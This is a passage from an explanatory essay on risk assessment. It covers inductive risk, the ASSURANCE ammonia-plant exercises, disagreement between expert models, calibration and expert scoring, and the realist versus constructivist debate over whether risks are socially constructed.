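Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that a scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept or reject it. Other people can then weigh that probability against the consequences of a mistake. He pointed out that the same vaccine might be meant for children or for animals. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a batch is contaminated, and the highest acceptable chance is 0.1% for children and 1% for animals. It might then be right to discard the batch if it is meant for children and to use it if it is meant for animals. A scientist who "accepted" that the batch was safe would serve one of these users badly, but if she reported the 0.5% chance, each could compare it with their own threshold.

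British safety regulation works roughly as Jeffrey recommends. *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* gives the example of a factory with 1,000 operators using a type of machine that kills one in 10,000 of its operators every year. A modification that prevents half the deaths would save 0.5 lives over ten years. Britain valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the factory would have to make the change if it cost less than £500,000. American estimates ranged from $4 million to $9 million per death, which would put the limit at between $2 million and $4.5 million. The assessor can report 0.5 lives in either country without taking a view on how much preventing a death is worth. But that figure assumes the factory is typical, so the reference class problem remains.

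Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.5%. His objection isn't very convincing, because having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further claim about it. For example, a woman can be fairly sure she locked the door without having investigated how sure she is.

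In 2000, Heather Douglas went further and argued that scientists face inductive risk long before they report a conclusion, including when they decide what to record as evidence. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and some slides were borderline. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks a false alarm, while leaving it out risks missing a carcinogen.

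Suppose a pathologist examines 100 rats, 50 of which received a chemical. Four of the untreated rats have tumours. Of the treated rats, eight clearly have tumours and six are borderline. If the pathologist leaves out the borderline cases, the tumour rate is 16% in the treated group and 8% in the untreated group, a difference of eight percentage points. If she includes them, the treated rate is 28% and the difference is 20 points. Any probability of harm that someone later calculates from her counts will depend on that choice. A government official who wants to make the value judgments himself therefore receives figures that already reflect some of them.

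A larger experiment would reduce the effect of chance, but if borderline slides turned up at the same rate, 5,000 treated rats would produce 600 of them and leave the same gap between 8 and 20 points. A better stain or a genetic test might shrink the gap by revealing what the borderline slides contain.

The philosopher Gregor Betz defended something close to Jeffrey's view in 2013. He argued that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. The pathologist can report that the difference is between 8 and 20 percentage points, depending on how one classifies six slides. She can keep weakening her claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. She then still accepts some claims, such as that there were 50 rats in the cage, but she would accept these without hesitation on any plausible view of how bad an error would be.

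In this example hedging seems better than picking a number. It moves the value judgement to the official, who can at least see that he is making one. If the law bans chemicals that raise the tumour rate by more than ten points, he has to decide what to do about the six slides. (He will probably ask the pathologist what she thinks.)

Hedging gets harder as the choices accumulate. An assessor who extrapolates from rats to people also has to choose how to convert the dose and what to assume about doses too low to test. If she faces ten choices with two defensible options each, there are 1,024 combinations. She could report only the highest and lowest results, but they might be so far apart that an official learns almost nothing. Someone also has to decide which options are defensible enough to include. Betz can reply that an honest assessor must report a useless range when scientists know very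 little, and that officials should not expect a narrower one to be more reliable. This is a fair point, but an assessor with a deadline will still be tempted to narrow the range.

### The number and its use

When people only set a threshold, Rudner's argument applies only to how they use a figure. The regulator and the toy manufacturer disagree about a recall, not about the 5%. The British and American values for a life also affect only how people use a risk figure. The choice of a denominator determines which figure people look at, but deaths per ton is still a fact. But when people combine different harms into one score, the weights they give those harms become part of the number.

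The choice of reference class and the classification of Douglas's borderline slides affect the number even when everybody agrees on what to measure. Two careful people can estimate the probability that a particular tank will leak, or count the rats with tumours, from the same evidence and get different answers. For a common pump with thousands of years of combined service, their answers may differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but for a plant unlike any that exists, the choice of what to compare it with could easily matter more than all the available data.

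## Do experts who assess the same hazard reach the same figure?

The European Commission has twice funded research on how much careful analysts differ in practice by having several teams analyse an ammonia plant. Fertiliser makers store ammonia in bulk as a liquid. If a tank or pipe breaks, the ammonia can form a toxic cloud that drifts over people's homes.

In the first exercise, between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams from several countries analysed the same installation. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the installation had a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and some pressurised storage. The consultancy Technica planned to analyse it twice with its own software, once with the default settings and once with data its staff had prepared more carefully. Markert, Nivolianitou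 and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the organisers couldn't trace the causes in enough detail. The Commission therefore paid for a second exercise.

### Seven teams at one plant

The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. The seven teams came from Britain's safety regulator, a commercial consultancy, the University of Bologna and four research institutes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the organisers gave every team the same documents, the same invented weather and surroundings, and the same eleven accidents to analyse. The teams also visited the plant together and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team chose its own methods and sources of failure data.

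Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. In one accident, the arm connecting a truck to the plant breaks or comes loose during unloading. The teams' estimates for this accident ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 6.7 million years.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with the plant's safety. When the teams estimated how often a certain ten-inch pipe would break, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Lauridsen and colleagues put this down partly to ambiguous wording in the scenarios and partly to the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff. So they had everyone recalculate with the same inputs, including ten metres of pipe, 8,000 hours of use a year for some of the pipes, and ten truck deliveries a year. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest,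 before and after, for five of the eleven accidents:

| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the pipes, most of the disagreement disappeared once the teams were answering the same question. Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining spread was basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures for four of the eleven accidents, the highest estimate was still more than 200 times the lowest. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

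One team caused most of the spread in the estimates for the truck's unloading arm. It divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off while still connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure records existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate was 40 times the lowest. But the team wasn't necessarily wrong, because drivers do sometimes pull away too early, and an analyst who leaves this out for lack of data in effect gives it a probability of zero.

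Two teams took the refrigerated tank's failure rate from the same source, but one team used 1 in 2 million per year and the other used 1 in 100 million. The rates differed because the first team classed the tank as one with a protective outer shell and the second classed it as one with full containment, which is an example of the reference class problem.

The teams also disagreed about what the "catastrophic rupture" of this tank meant. Some assumed that its whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk, ahead of failure rates and models of how a gas cloud spreads.

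Some of the differences came from gaps in knowledge. If a ship's tank breaks, part of the ammonia dissolves in the water and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the part that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. For calm weather, one team calculated that the cloud could still kill 1% of people within half an hour at a distance of 65 metres, while two others put that distance at 10 kilometres. Better experiments could narrow these differences without settling any question of values.

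### What the teams agreed on

These differences matter to town planners, who use a measure called individual risk, the yearly probability that an accident will kill someone who stays at one spot around the clock. Five teams produced comparable maps of it. The zone where this risk exceeded one in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres on one map and 1,310 metres on another. For one in a million, the limit that the Dutch authorities used for new plants, the radius ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. A house 1,200 metres away would therefore have been acceptable on some maps and not on others.

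On another question, the teams' disagreement made no difference. Dutch rules also limited accidents that kill many people at once, and at a frequency of one in 100,000 per year the limit was ten deaths. The teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000. All of them were over the limit, so an official could have refused permission without deciding which team to believe. (The organisers had put an unrealistically large population near the plant to bring out the differences.)

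The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all six ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as the least likely. This agreement was somewhat fragile, since only four of the six still ranked it last after the recalculation.

The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, rather than estimating frequencies. By this method, a burst truck tank was among the *most* likely accidents, because it took only one or two failures. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is of little use without judging how good each one is. One very strong barrier can be better than three weak ones.

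The agreement among the other six gives some support for using risk analysis to compare options. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, concludes that the method has proved useful for finding the main contributors to a risk and for choosing between designs. But he thinks comparing the result with a fixed limit is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analyst describes the uncertainties. One reason comparisons between designs are more reliable is that errors often cancel. If a team's model makes every gas cloud twice as long as it should be, it overstates the risk of both designs but may still rank them correctly.

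### Checking the models against a real cloud

Waiting for the plant to fail was not a practical way to find out which of the seven teams was right. The analysis's predictions of how ammonia spreads are easier to test, because researchers have released ammonia on purpose. In 1983 they released 10 to 41 tonnes at a time in the Nevada desert and measured the gas downwind.

Gant (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, reports an exercise in which 21 teams tried to reproduce the measurements from these and some later trials. At any given distance, the predictions differed from the measurements by a factor of up to 10 or 100. Teams that used the same model mostly got different results, so the predictions depended on who ran the model as well as on the model itself. Yet most models, given suitable inputs, met the usual standards for agreement with the data. No type of model was best,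 and some simple charts did as well as detailed simulations of the airflow.

Authorities can remove the disagreement by requiring everyone to use the same method. In the Netherlands, they prescribed a single program, in one version and with fixed settings. Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, call this "scientifically unsatisfactory" because it reduces the user's influence without bringing the results closer to reality. They also worry that it discourages people from improving the models. A clear advantage is that a company can't pick the consultant whose answer suits it best. But the results are objective only in the sense that everyone follows the same rules, and they could all be wrong by the same amount.

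### Radioactive strawberries

Members of a group working under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also got different results when they used their own models to predict how much radioactivity fruit would contain after contamination. *Radionuclides in fruit systems* covers two of the group's tasks, in which radioactive caesium fell on strawberries, apples and blackcurrants, either all at once or continuously. The models' predictions differed by up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000.

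Linkov and Burmistrov (2003), in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, examined the sources of such differences in three of the group's tasks. Where the modellers found a task unclear, their first predictions were up to seven orders of magnitude apart, the difference between a gram and ten tonnes. The differences narrowed to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the task, only after the modellers had met several times to discuss specific assumptions.

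Analysts usually deal with uncertainty by varying a model's inputs and seeing how much the output changes. Linkov and Burmistrov found that varying the inputs accounted for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of difference, but that the largest differences came from how the modellers interpreted the task and which approximations they made. A modeller who varied only her own inputs would therefore have reported a range that was far too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues mention the same problem in an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems, where each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams.

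Agreement that people reach by talking is ambiguous evidence. The modellers may have realised that they had been answering different questions, which would be progress, but they may also have deferred to the most confident person in the room. Measurements can help to distinguish these explanations. The HPA, then Britain's public health agency, compared its own fruit model with the group's results and with an experiment on strawberries. The model's predictions fell within the very wide range of the other models' predictions. Most were within a factor of two or three of the measured contamination, so at least one model in that range was fairly accurate for strawberries.

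### The shuttle and the reactors

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about one in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that, at the lower figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

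The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster. That is about one in 68, close to the engineers' estimate. But Feynman was comparing the figures because Challenger was lost, so it is fairer to count only the 110 flights that came afterwards. One of them, Columbia's in 2003, ended in disaster. The probability of at least one loss in 110 flights was 67% if the true chance per flight was one in 100, and 0.11% if it was one in 100,000.

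This is strong evidence against the managers' figure, even allowing for the changes NASA made to the shuttle after 1986. But the record is too short to show that one in 100 is correct, since one loss would also have been unsurprising if the true chance had been one in 50 or one in 200.

The nuclear record is harder to interpret. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of meltdowns at that rate was 0.7. The actual number, including three at Fukushima and one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, was five, or one in every 2,900 reactor-years.

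The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, the tsunami, so they are not independent evidence. Counting them as one accident brings the total to three, and three or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the 1975 figure were right for all reactors. But the 1975 study was about American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design that no American company would have been allowed to build. The United States had had one meltdown in fewer than 4,000 reactor-years, which would happen by chance nearly one time in five if the figure were right. On the other hand, including the partial meltdowns at a few early power plants gives a higher rate than one in 2,900.

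The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it may have been about right for the reactors it covered. Even after decades of operation, how accurate people judge it to be depends on which reactors and accidents they count.

### Rain and road deaths

Disagreements as large as those about ammonia are typical of rare accidents but much less common for frequent, well-recorded events. In Great Britain, the police count a road death if the person dies within 30 days of the crash. From 2012 to 2019, the yearly total stayed between 1,713 and 1,793. Within that period, using each year's total to predict the next would have been accurate to within 4%. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, the total fell to 1,460, and the same method would have given a figure 20% too high.

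Weather forecasters estimate probabilities well, even though the weather is changeable. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and they repeat the exercise hundreds of times a year, an advantage few safety engineers have.

Well-calibrated forecasters can still disagree. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they never give the same figure for the same day. The second forecaster's figures are more useful for planning because they show which days are more likely to be wet.

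The Brier score measures this difference. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.15. Two assessors can therefore disagree about every case while both are well calibrated, and a long enough record can still show that one is better.

### Scoring the experts

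For rare hazards there is no such record, so some researchers test the experts instead. In structured expert judgement, an organiser asks experts for estimates using a fixed procedure and combines the answers using a stated rule. The best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, includes calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

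Suppose there are ten such questions. One engineer's ranges contain the right answer nine times and another's only four times. If each of the second engineer's ranges had a 90% chance of being right, a result that bad would happen about once in 7,000 tries, so he is almost certainly overconfident. The organiser then gives the second engineer's opinion on the ammonia plant little or no weight. The first engineer could have got nine right by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method also gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow.

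Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies of this kind in 2017. In most of them, weighting the experts by their scores gave better results than weighting them equally, even on questions that weren't used to set the weights. This is encouraging, although Cooke was evaluating his own method.

The procedure takes a lot of work. In one project at GNS Science, a New Zealand geological institute, twelve experts had to assess about 130 probabilities in two half-days. The organisers found the calibration questions very time-consuming to write and had difficulty getting people to accept them, though the feedback afterwards was positive. They later applied their methods to eruptions at White Island, a volcano that tourists used to visit. An eruption there killed 22 people in 2019, but a single eruption can't show whether an earlier probability estimate was good.

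A deeper problem is that calibration questions have to have answers. An engineer who is good at estimating how often ordinary pumps fail may be much worse at estimating how often a 15,000-tonne tank does. Testing people on the first and trusting them on the second assumes that the skill carries over, and the rarer the accident, the harder this is to check. (A similar problem arises with people who forecast the dangers of AI.)

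### What disagreement proves

The ammonia exercises are strong evidence against the idea that a risk figure is the same whoever measures it. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that they promised agreement only between rational people with *identical* evidence, and that the seven teams had the same documents but different experience. That reply would defend the principle, but it would be little help to a mayor, who can only hire teams like these and may get a different figure from each.

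But disagreement among experts shows much less about accuracy. Aven, in *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), separates an assessment's reliability, meaning whether different analysts and methods give consistent results, from its validity, meaning whether it measures what it set out to measure. He finds that risk assessments don't satisfy either criterion in general, though they do under certain conditions. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that there is little academic work on validity given how widely industry uses these methods. Most of the evidence about rare accidents therefore concerns whether experts agree, which is easier to study than whether they are right.

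If six teams give six different frequencies for the same clearly defined accident, at most one can be exactly right. Some may still be closer than others, and sometimes there is an easy way to find out which. At ten deliveries a year, the highest recalculated figure for the truck's unloading arm implies one failure in about 4,800 deliveries, and the lowest implies one in 67 million. If someone collected the records of 50,000 deliveries at similar plants, the team with the highest figure should expect about ten failures, and the team with the lowest should expect none.

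## If risks are constructed, is every assessment only an opinion?

If the records of 50,000 ammonia deliveries contained no failures, the team that expected ten would have been wrong. Realists about risk, who hold that risks exist whether or not anyone recognises them, argue that an estimate can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Constructivists can accept that unloading arms really break, but they hold that a breaking arm becomes a "risk" only because people have singled it out, linked it to a harm and decided that the harm matters.

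### What realists think exists

The best-known realist definition of risk comes from *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (Rosa, 1998). Rosa, who objected to Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger, defined a risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition depends on people, since nothing would be at stake if nobody valued anything, but a risk can exist without anyone knowing about it. Rosa added that some accounts of a risk are better than others, even though none is perfect.

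On this definition, almost everything a person does involves risk. A man eating a boiled egg is at risk because he might choke, and his life is at stake. A regulator, however, wants to know which risks are large. Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if a risk is simply a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low or compare it with another. They prefer to define risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something people value.

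Both definitions mention uncertainty, which raises the question of who is uncertain. Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, answers that nobody can accurately foresee the future and that no one with normal senses would dispute this. He concludes that uncertainty exists "objectively", meaning that practically everyone would agree about it. This argument works well for next year's weather but less well for Kaplan and Garrick's rattlesnake, because the people who put it in the mailbox knew it was there and the mailbox's owner didn't.

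Aven, who co-wrote a 2011 paper with Renn and Rosa on whether risk exists objectively, bases his own answer on separating risk from descriptions of it. In the University of Stavanger podcast, he accepts that risk assessment results are social constructions, because social factors influence them despite scientific procedures meant to limit that influence. But he denies that this makes risk itself a construction. Merkelsen (2011), in *The constitutive element of probabilistic agency in risk*, replies that separating the concept of risk from its practical use violates the ordinary meaning of the word. He concludes that risks are real only within a "subjective ontology", meaning roughly that they exist only from somebody's point of view.

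The philosophers Campbell and Currie defend risk analysis more bluntly in *Against Beck* (2006), arguing that Beck misunderstands probability and insurance and that his attempt to identify risk with the perception of risk fails. If the two were the same, nobody could be mistaken about a risk, and a chemical would become safer whenever people stopped worrying about it. Beck can hardly have meant this, since his book is largely about hazards people can't perceive without scientific instruments. He may have meant only that politicians respond to risks as people perceive them, which is much more plausible.

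### What constructivists think people make

Slovic takes the most moderate constructivist position, that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. He uses "danger" in its everyday sense, not Luhmann's. Jasanoff's *The Songlines of Risk* (1999) describes two stronger positions and contrasts them with a realist one.

Jasanoff's example of a realist is Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. Breyer thought that experts could usually discover the rational way to regulate a hazard, and that regulation failed because of tunnel vision, public fears and badly designed institutions. Constructivists think he misses how history and culture affect what each society fears. According to Jasanoff, Americans fear cancer more than the British do, and the French are more tolerant of nuclear power than the Germans are.

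The third approach, which she finds the most challenging, treats risk analysis as a language that gives some people power. Once officials describe a problem as a risk, people who can calculate become the experts and others struggle to be heard. The residents of a street might object to a waste incinerator because nobody consulted them, but if the only permitted question is how many cancers it will cause, their objection counts as irrelevant. The historian of insurance François Ewald took this idea furthest. "Nothing is a risk in itself", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Ontology in Modernity Risks* (Jacobsen, 2011), adding that anything can be one, depending on how people analyse the danger.

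Ewald's remark is fairly plausible as a description of insurance but false as a claim about fires. A fire becomes an insurable risk only after somebody has defined the policy, grouped similar houses and set a premium.

### The construction of what?

In *The Social Construction of What?*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) lists many things that writers have called socially constructed, including danger, emotions, quarks and Zulu nationalism. He recommends asking what the point of such a claim is before trying to define it. Such claims usually start from the idea that something "is not inevitable". Many writers go on to say that it is bad and that people should change or abolish it, but neither conclusion follows from the first claim. Hacking also observes that most such claims are independent of each other, so someone can consistently think that brotherhood is a construct and that youth homelessness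 is real enough.

The question in his title is useful for a hazard such as asbestos. Weavers were working in British asbestos mills in 1890, but factory inspectors first reported that the dust was harmful in 1898, and doctors named the lung disease asbestosis in the 1920s. So in 1890 people still had to produce the *idea* that asbestos was a serious threat to workers, by putting dust under microscopes and examining the lungs of the dead. Hilgartner's account of how something becomes a risk object fits this history well.

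People also made the *classifications*, and could have made different ones. American regulators defined asbestos as six named minerals, but much of the harmful fibre at a mine in Libby, Montana, belonged to two others, winchite and richterite. The usual method for measuring asbestos in workplace air counts only fibres that are longer than five micrometres and at least three times as long as they are wide, so a laboratory reports ten fibres for a sample that contains ten of that size and 90 shorter ones.

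But the dust would have scarred the weaver's lungs even if nobody had thought of the idea or the classification. People did produce his exposure in the ordinary sense that they dug up the mineral, built the mill and hired him. A realist can accept this, because it is a claim about what caused his exposure and doesn't imply that believing in the harm created it.

Rosa would say that the weaver was at risk in 1890. Slovic could say that he was in danger but that no one had yet constructed the risk. They disagree mainly about what the word "risk" means, since both would expect him to have the same chance of falling ill.

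How often such workers fell ill doesn't depend on the words used. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in dusty parts of a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when fewer than one would have been expected to at national death rates. Even if everyone at the factory had agreed beforehand to expect one death, they would have been wrong.

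Even strong constructivists find it hard to avoid talking as if risks exist apart from perception. In *Risk and Culture* (2024), an essay about Douglas and Wildavsky's book of the same name, John Adams writes that "all risk is perceived", because risk concerns the future and the future exists only in the imagination. He then describes how ignorance hid the risks of asbestos and smoking, but risks that existed only in people's perceptions couldn't be hidden from all of them.

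A single figure for "the risk of asbestos" is much more of a construction than the scarring is. Jasanoff complains that risk assessments often examine one substance at a time and play down smoking among asbestos workers. In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published death rates from lung cancer for American insulation workers and for other men:

| Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year | Never smoked | Smoked |
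|---|---|---|
| Other men | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos insulation workers | 58 | 602 |

Asbestos was associated with 47 extra deaths among men who had never smoked and 479 among smokers, so an average for all workers depends on how many of them smoked. The 602 deaths among smokers exposed to asbestos also can't be divided neatly between the two causes. If the rates reflect causes, avoiding asbestos would have prevented 479 of them and never smoking would have prevented 544, which adds up to far more than 602. A tobacco company and an asbestos company could each use this table to blame the other without changing any numbers.

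### Facts and values in the same figure

Hansson thinks realists and constructivists both oversimplify risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, he doubts that the standard "objective risk" is the only sense of risk anyone needs. He proposes identifying the factual and value-laden parts of a statement about risk and working out how they are combined. For asbestos, the eleven deaths are factual, while whether to count a worker who is breathless but alive, and for how much, depends on values.

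The sociologist Michael Carolan takes a similar position, but he is more interested in how people come to believe a claim about risk. *Risk, Trust and 'The Beyond' of the Environment* (Carolan 2006) starts from critical realism, a philosophy associated with Roy Bhaskar, according to which the world has a structure of its own but people know about it only through social processes. Carolan therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat a statement about risk as simply a report of what exists.

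His example is mad cow disease, or BSE. After the first American case, in December 2003, he interviewed 28 grain and beef producers near the affected farm in Washington State. One trusted the government's assurances and said "I almost have to". Another thought officials were playing down the true risks. Neither man could see the prions, the abnormal proteins thought to cause the disease, so each relied on people he trusted.

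Carolan also argues that an apparently healthy cow may carry prions without having BSE, because the disease doesn't exist until the animal shows symptoms or someone opens it up and finds damage. This is best understood as a claim about classification. Someone worried about getting ill from a steak needs to know whether it contains prions, whatever vets call the cow's condition.

Social relations can affect the data too. The Department of Agriculture asked farmers to volunteer cattle that could no longer walk, and said that its expanded testing would detect BSE even if only one animal in ten million had it. But a farmer could lose the whole herd after a positive test, and Carolan mentions that farmers could instead "shoot, shovel and shut up". If farmers buried their sick cows, a year without positive tests would be much weaker evidence that American beef was safe, but it would not be evidence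 that the disease was a social construct.

Wong and Lockie (2018), in *Sociology, Risk and the Environment*, think sociologists have kept the material and the social too far apart, and propose studying how each helps produce the other. The buried cows are an example. The disease gives farmers a reason to hide animals, and hiding them affects what officials know about the disease and therefore how they respond.

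### From "constructed" to "arbitrary"

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) attacks the view that any assessment is as good as any other. She attributes this view to Douglas and Wildavsky, whom she calls cultural relativists, and objects that "constructs don't kill people", whereas faulty reactors and badly stored poisons do.

She thinks relativists rely on an all-or-nothing argument, in which imperfect knowledge counts as no better than ideology. In the 1950s, American shoe shops X-rayed their customers' feet to check the fit. Studies later showed that the radiation was harmful, and the practice ended. The researchers had values and incomplete knowledge, but they still had better reasons for their view than the shopkeepers had for theirs.

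She also points out that promises and contracts are binding even though people construct them. This shows that a construction needn't be a matter of taste, but it's a weak analogy for a risk estimate, because agreeing on an estimate doesn't make it accurate in the way that agreeing to a contract makes it binding. Insurance is a better example. If one house in 1,000 burns down each year and an insurer sets its premiums as if the figure were one in 10,000, it will collect about a tenth of what it needs to pay claims.

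The view she criticizes may be less common among constructivists than she suggests. Douglas and Wildavsky did write that no one can say one view of risk is better or worse, although, as she observes, they also admitted their own bias and argued that life was getting safer. Many other constructivists reject the relativist conclusion. Boholm and Corvellec deny that the construction of risk is arbitrary, and Carolan says that statements about risk can be more or less valid. Hacking's point also applies here, since even if people could have assessed something differently, they might not have assessed it as well.

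The factual parts of an assessment are therefore more than opinion, because events can prove them wrong. Measurements can't refute a value judgment, such as an assessor's decision to leave temporary workers out of the death toll. But people can ask him why those deaths matter less, and he may have no answer that he would accept if he were a temporary worker himself. In other cases, assessors may disagree and both have decent reasons, as when one counts a death as equal to ten injuries and another counts it as equal to a hundred. Neither choice is then arbitrary, but the evidence doesn't settle which to use.

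### What makes one assessment better?

A mayor with two risk assessments needs a way to choose between them, even if neither is free of values. Shrader-Frechette proposes what she calls scientific proceduralism, which rejects both relativism and the "naive positivism" of engineers who think they can estimate risks without making value judgements. In her view an assessment is more objective if it explains and predicts what happens, if its authors revise it when new facts appear, and if it survives criticism from scientists and from the people who would bear the risk. She wants regulators to check assessors' probabilities against accident records, and the government to pay for a second assessment when industry has produced the first.

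One of her examples is Maxey Flats, a radioactive waste dump in Kentucky. In 1962 geologists calculated that plutonium buried there would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Ten years after the site opened, people found plutonium two miles away. She puts the error at six orders of magnitude, but her figures imply almost nine, because the plutonium travelled about 600 million times as fast as predicted.

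The example also illustrates an objection she discusses, that many probability estimates can't be tested by their predictions. Ten years were enough to refute the geologists because they were so badly wrong, but would have been far too short to confirm a correct estimate. She replies that assessments would be relativistic without such tests. That is a reason to want predictive tests, but it doesn't provide one for a reactor that might melt down once in a million years.

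The American philosopher Helen Longino put more weight on who criticises. Shrader-Frechette borrows her distinction between three kinds of values in science. Bias values involve deliberately misreading or omitting data to suit a purpose, and scientists can avoid them. Contextual values are personal, social or financial, such as a budget that forces an assessor to reuse old accident data. Constitutive values are part of the method, such as a rule about which observations to count, and no one can do science without them.

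An assessor may not notice her own constitutive values, especially if all her colleagues share them. Longino therefore regarded objectivity as something a community achieves by letting people with different assumptions criticise each other and by changing its views in response. At the railway meetings near Trollhättan, a botanist might have asked why the planners had listed a rare plant only as a threat to the timetable. Hermansson bases her defence of objectivity as an ideal on feminist work on knowledge, which includes Longino's.

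But criticism may never stop. Jasanoff describes how the media and the public can keep questioning methods, models and even scientists' integrity, sometimes until the disputed claims no longer support any policy. A cigarette company that employs a dozen sceptical scientists adds to the variety of assumptions under discussion, but it may also want the dispute to continue. Longino would reply that critics must also respond to criticism, and that they lose their claim to attention if they keep repeating a point others have answered. This is sensible, but someone has to decide when a point has been answered, and the company will dispute a decision against it.

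In 1996 the US National Research Council tried to build criticism into official procedure. Its report *Understanding Risk* recommended combining scientific analysis with deliberation among officials, experts and the people affected. Jasanoff contrasts this with the Red Book of 1983, which had kept assessment apart from politics. In the 1996 model, the participants help define the problem before the analysts start work, and can redefine it when results come in. They stop when they know enough to decide, even if scientific questions remain. If the planners at Hallandsås had asked the farmers first, they might have studied the wells before choosing a route.

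Breyer would have objected that deliberation lets public misunderstanding back into risk assessment. He cited research showing that people worry more about unfamiliar hazards than familiar ones, regardless of how many people each kills, and he wanted a prestigious group of experts with some independence from politics. Jasanoff answers that the Environmental Protection Agency had to open up its scientific advice after lawsuits and political attacks damaged its credibility. This is decent evidence that closed expert advice loses public trust, but not that open discussion produces better estimates. Farmers, for example, can say that wells matter but may not know how far the groundwater will fall.

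Carolan warns that making democratic deliberation "open" isn't enough when some participants have far more money and power than others. A company can send a lawyer and two toxicologists to every meeting, while a farmer needs someone to look after the cows in order to attend.

Aven's proposal is the easiest to adopt, because it changes only how assessors report their results. He wants them to report both a figure and the strength of the knowledge behind it. His example is a hypothetical analyst in the 1970s who estimates a 1% chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years. There were no strong signs of harm at the time, but people understood little about how diving affected the body, and a reader given only the 1% would not have known that. Many divers later became seriously ill.

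The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose one figure of 1% comes from 10,000 divers, of whom 100 fell ill. Another is a guess, and its author gives it about as much weight as a record of one illness among 100 divers. If four of the next 20 divers fall ill, the first figure rises to 1.04% and the second to 4.2%. An employer with the second figure has a much better reason to pay for medical research before sending more people down.

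Aven accepts rougher statements where precise numbers would be misleading. An assessor might say that a scenario has a probability below 1% but that the evidence is relatively weak, and then set out the evidence. He admits that even knowledge that seems strong can be wrong, so this approach won't prevent surprises.

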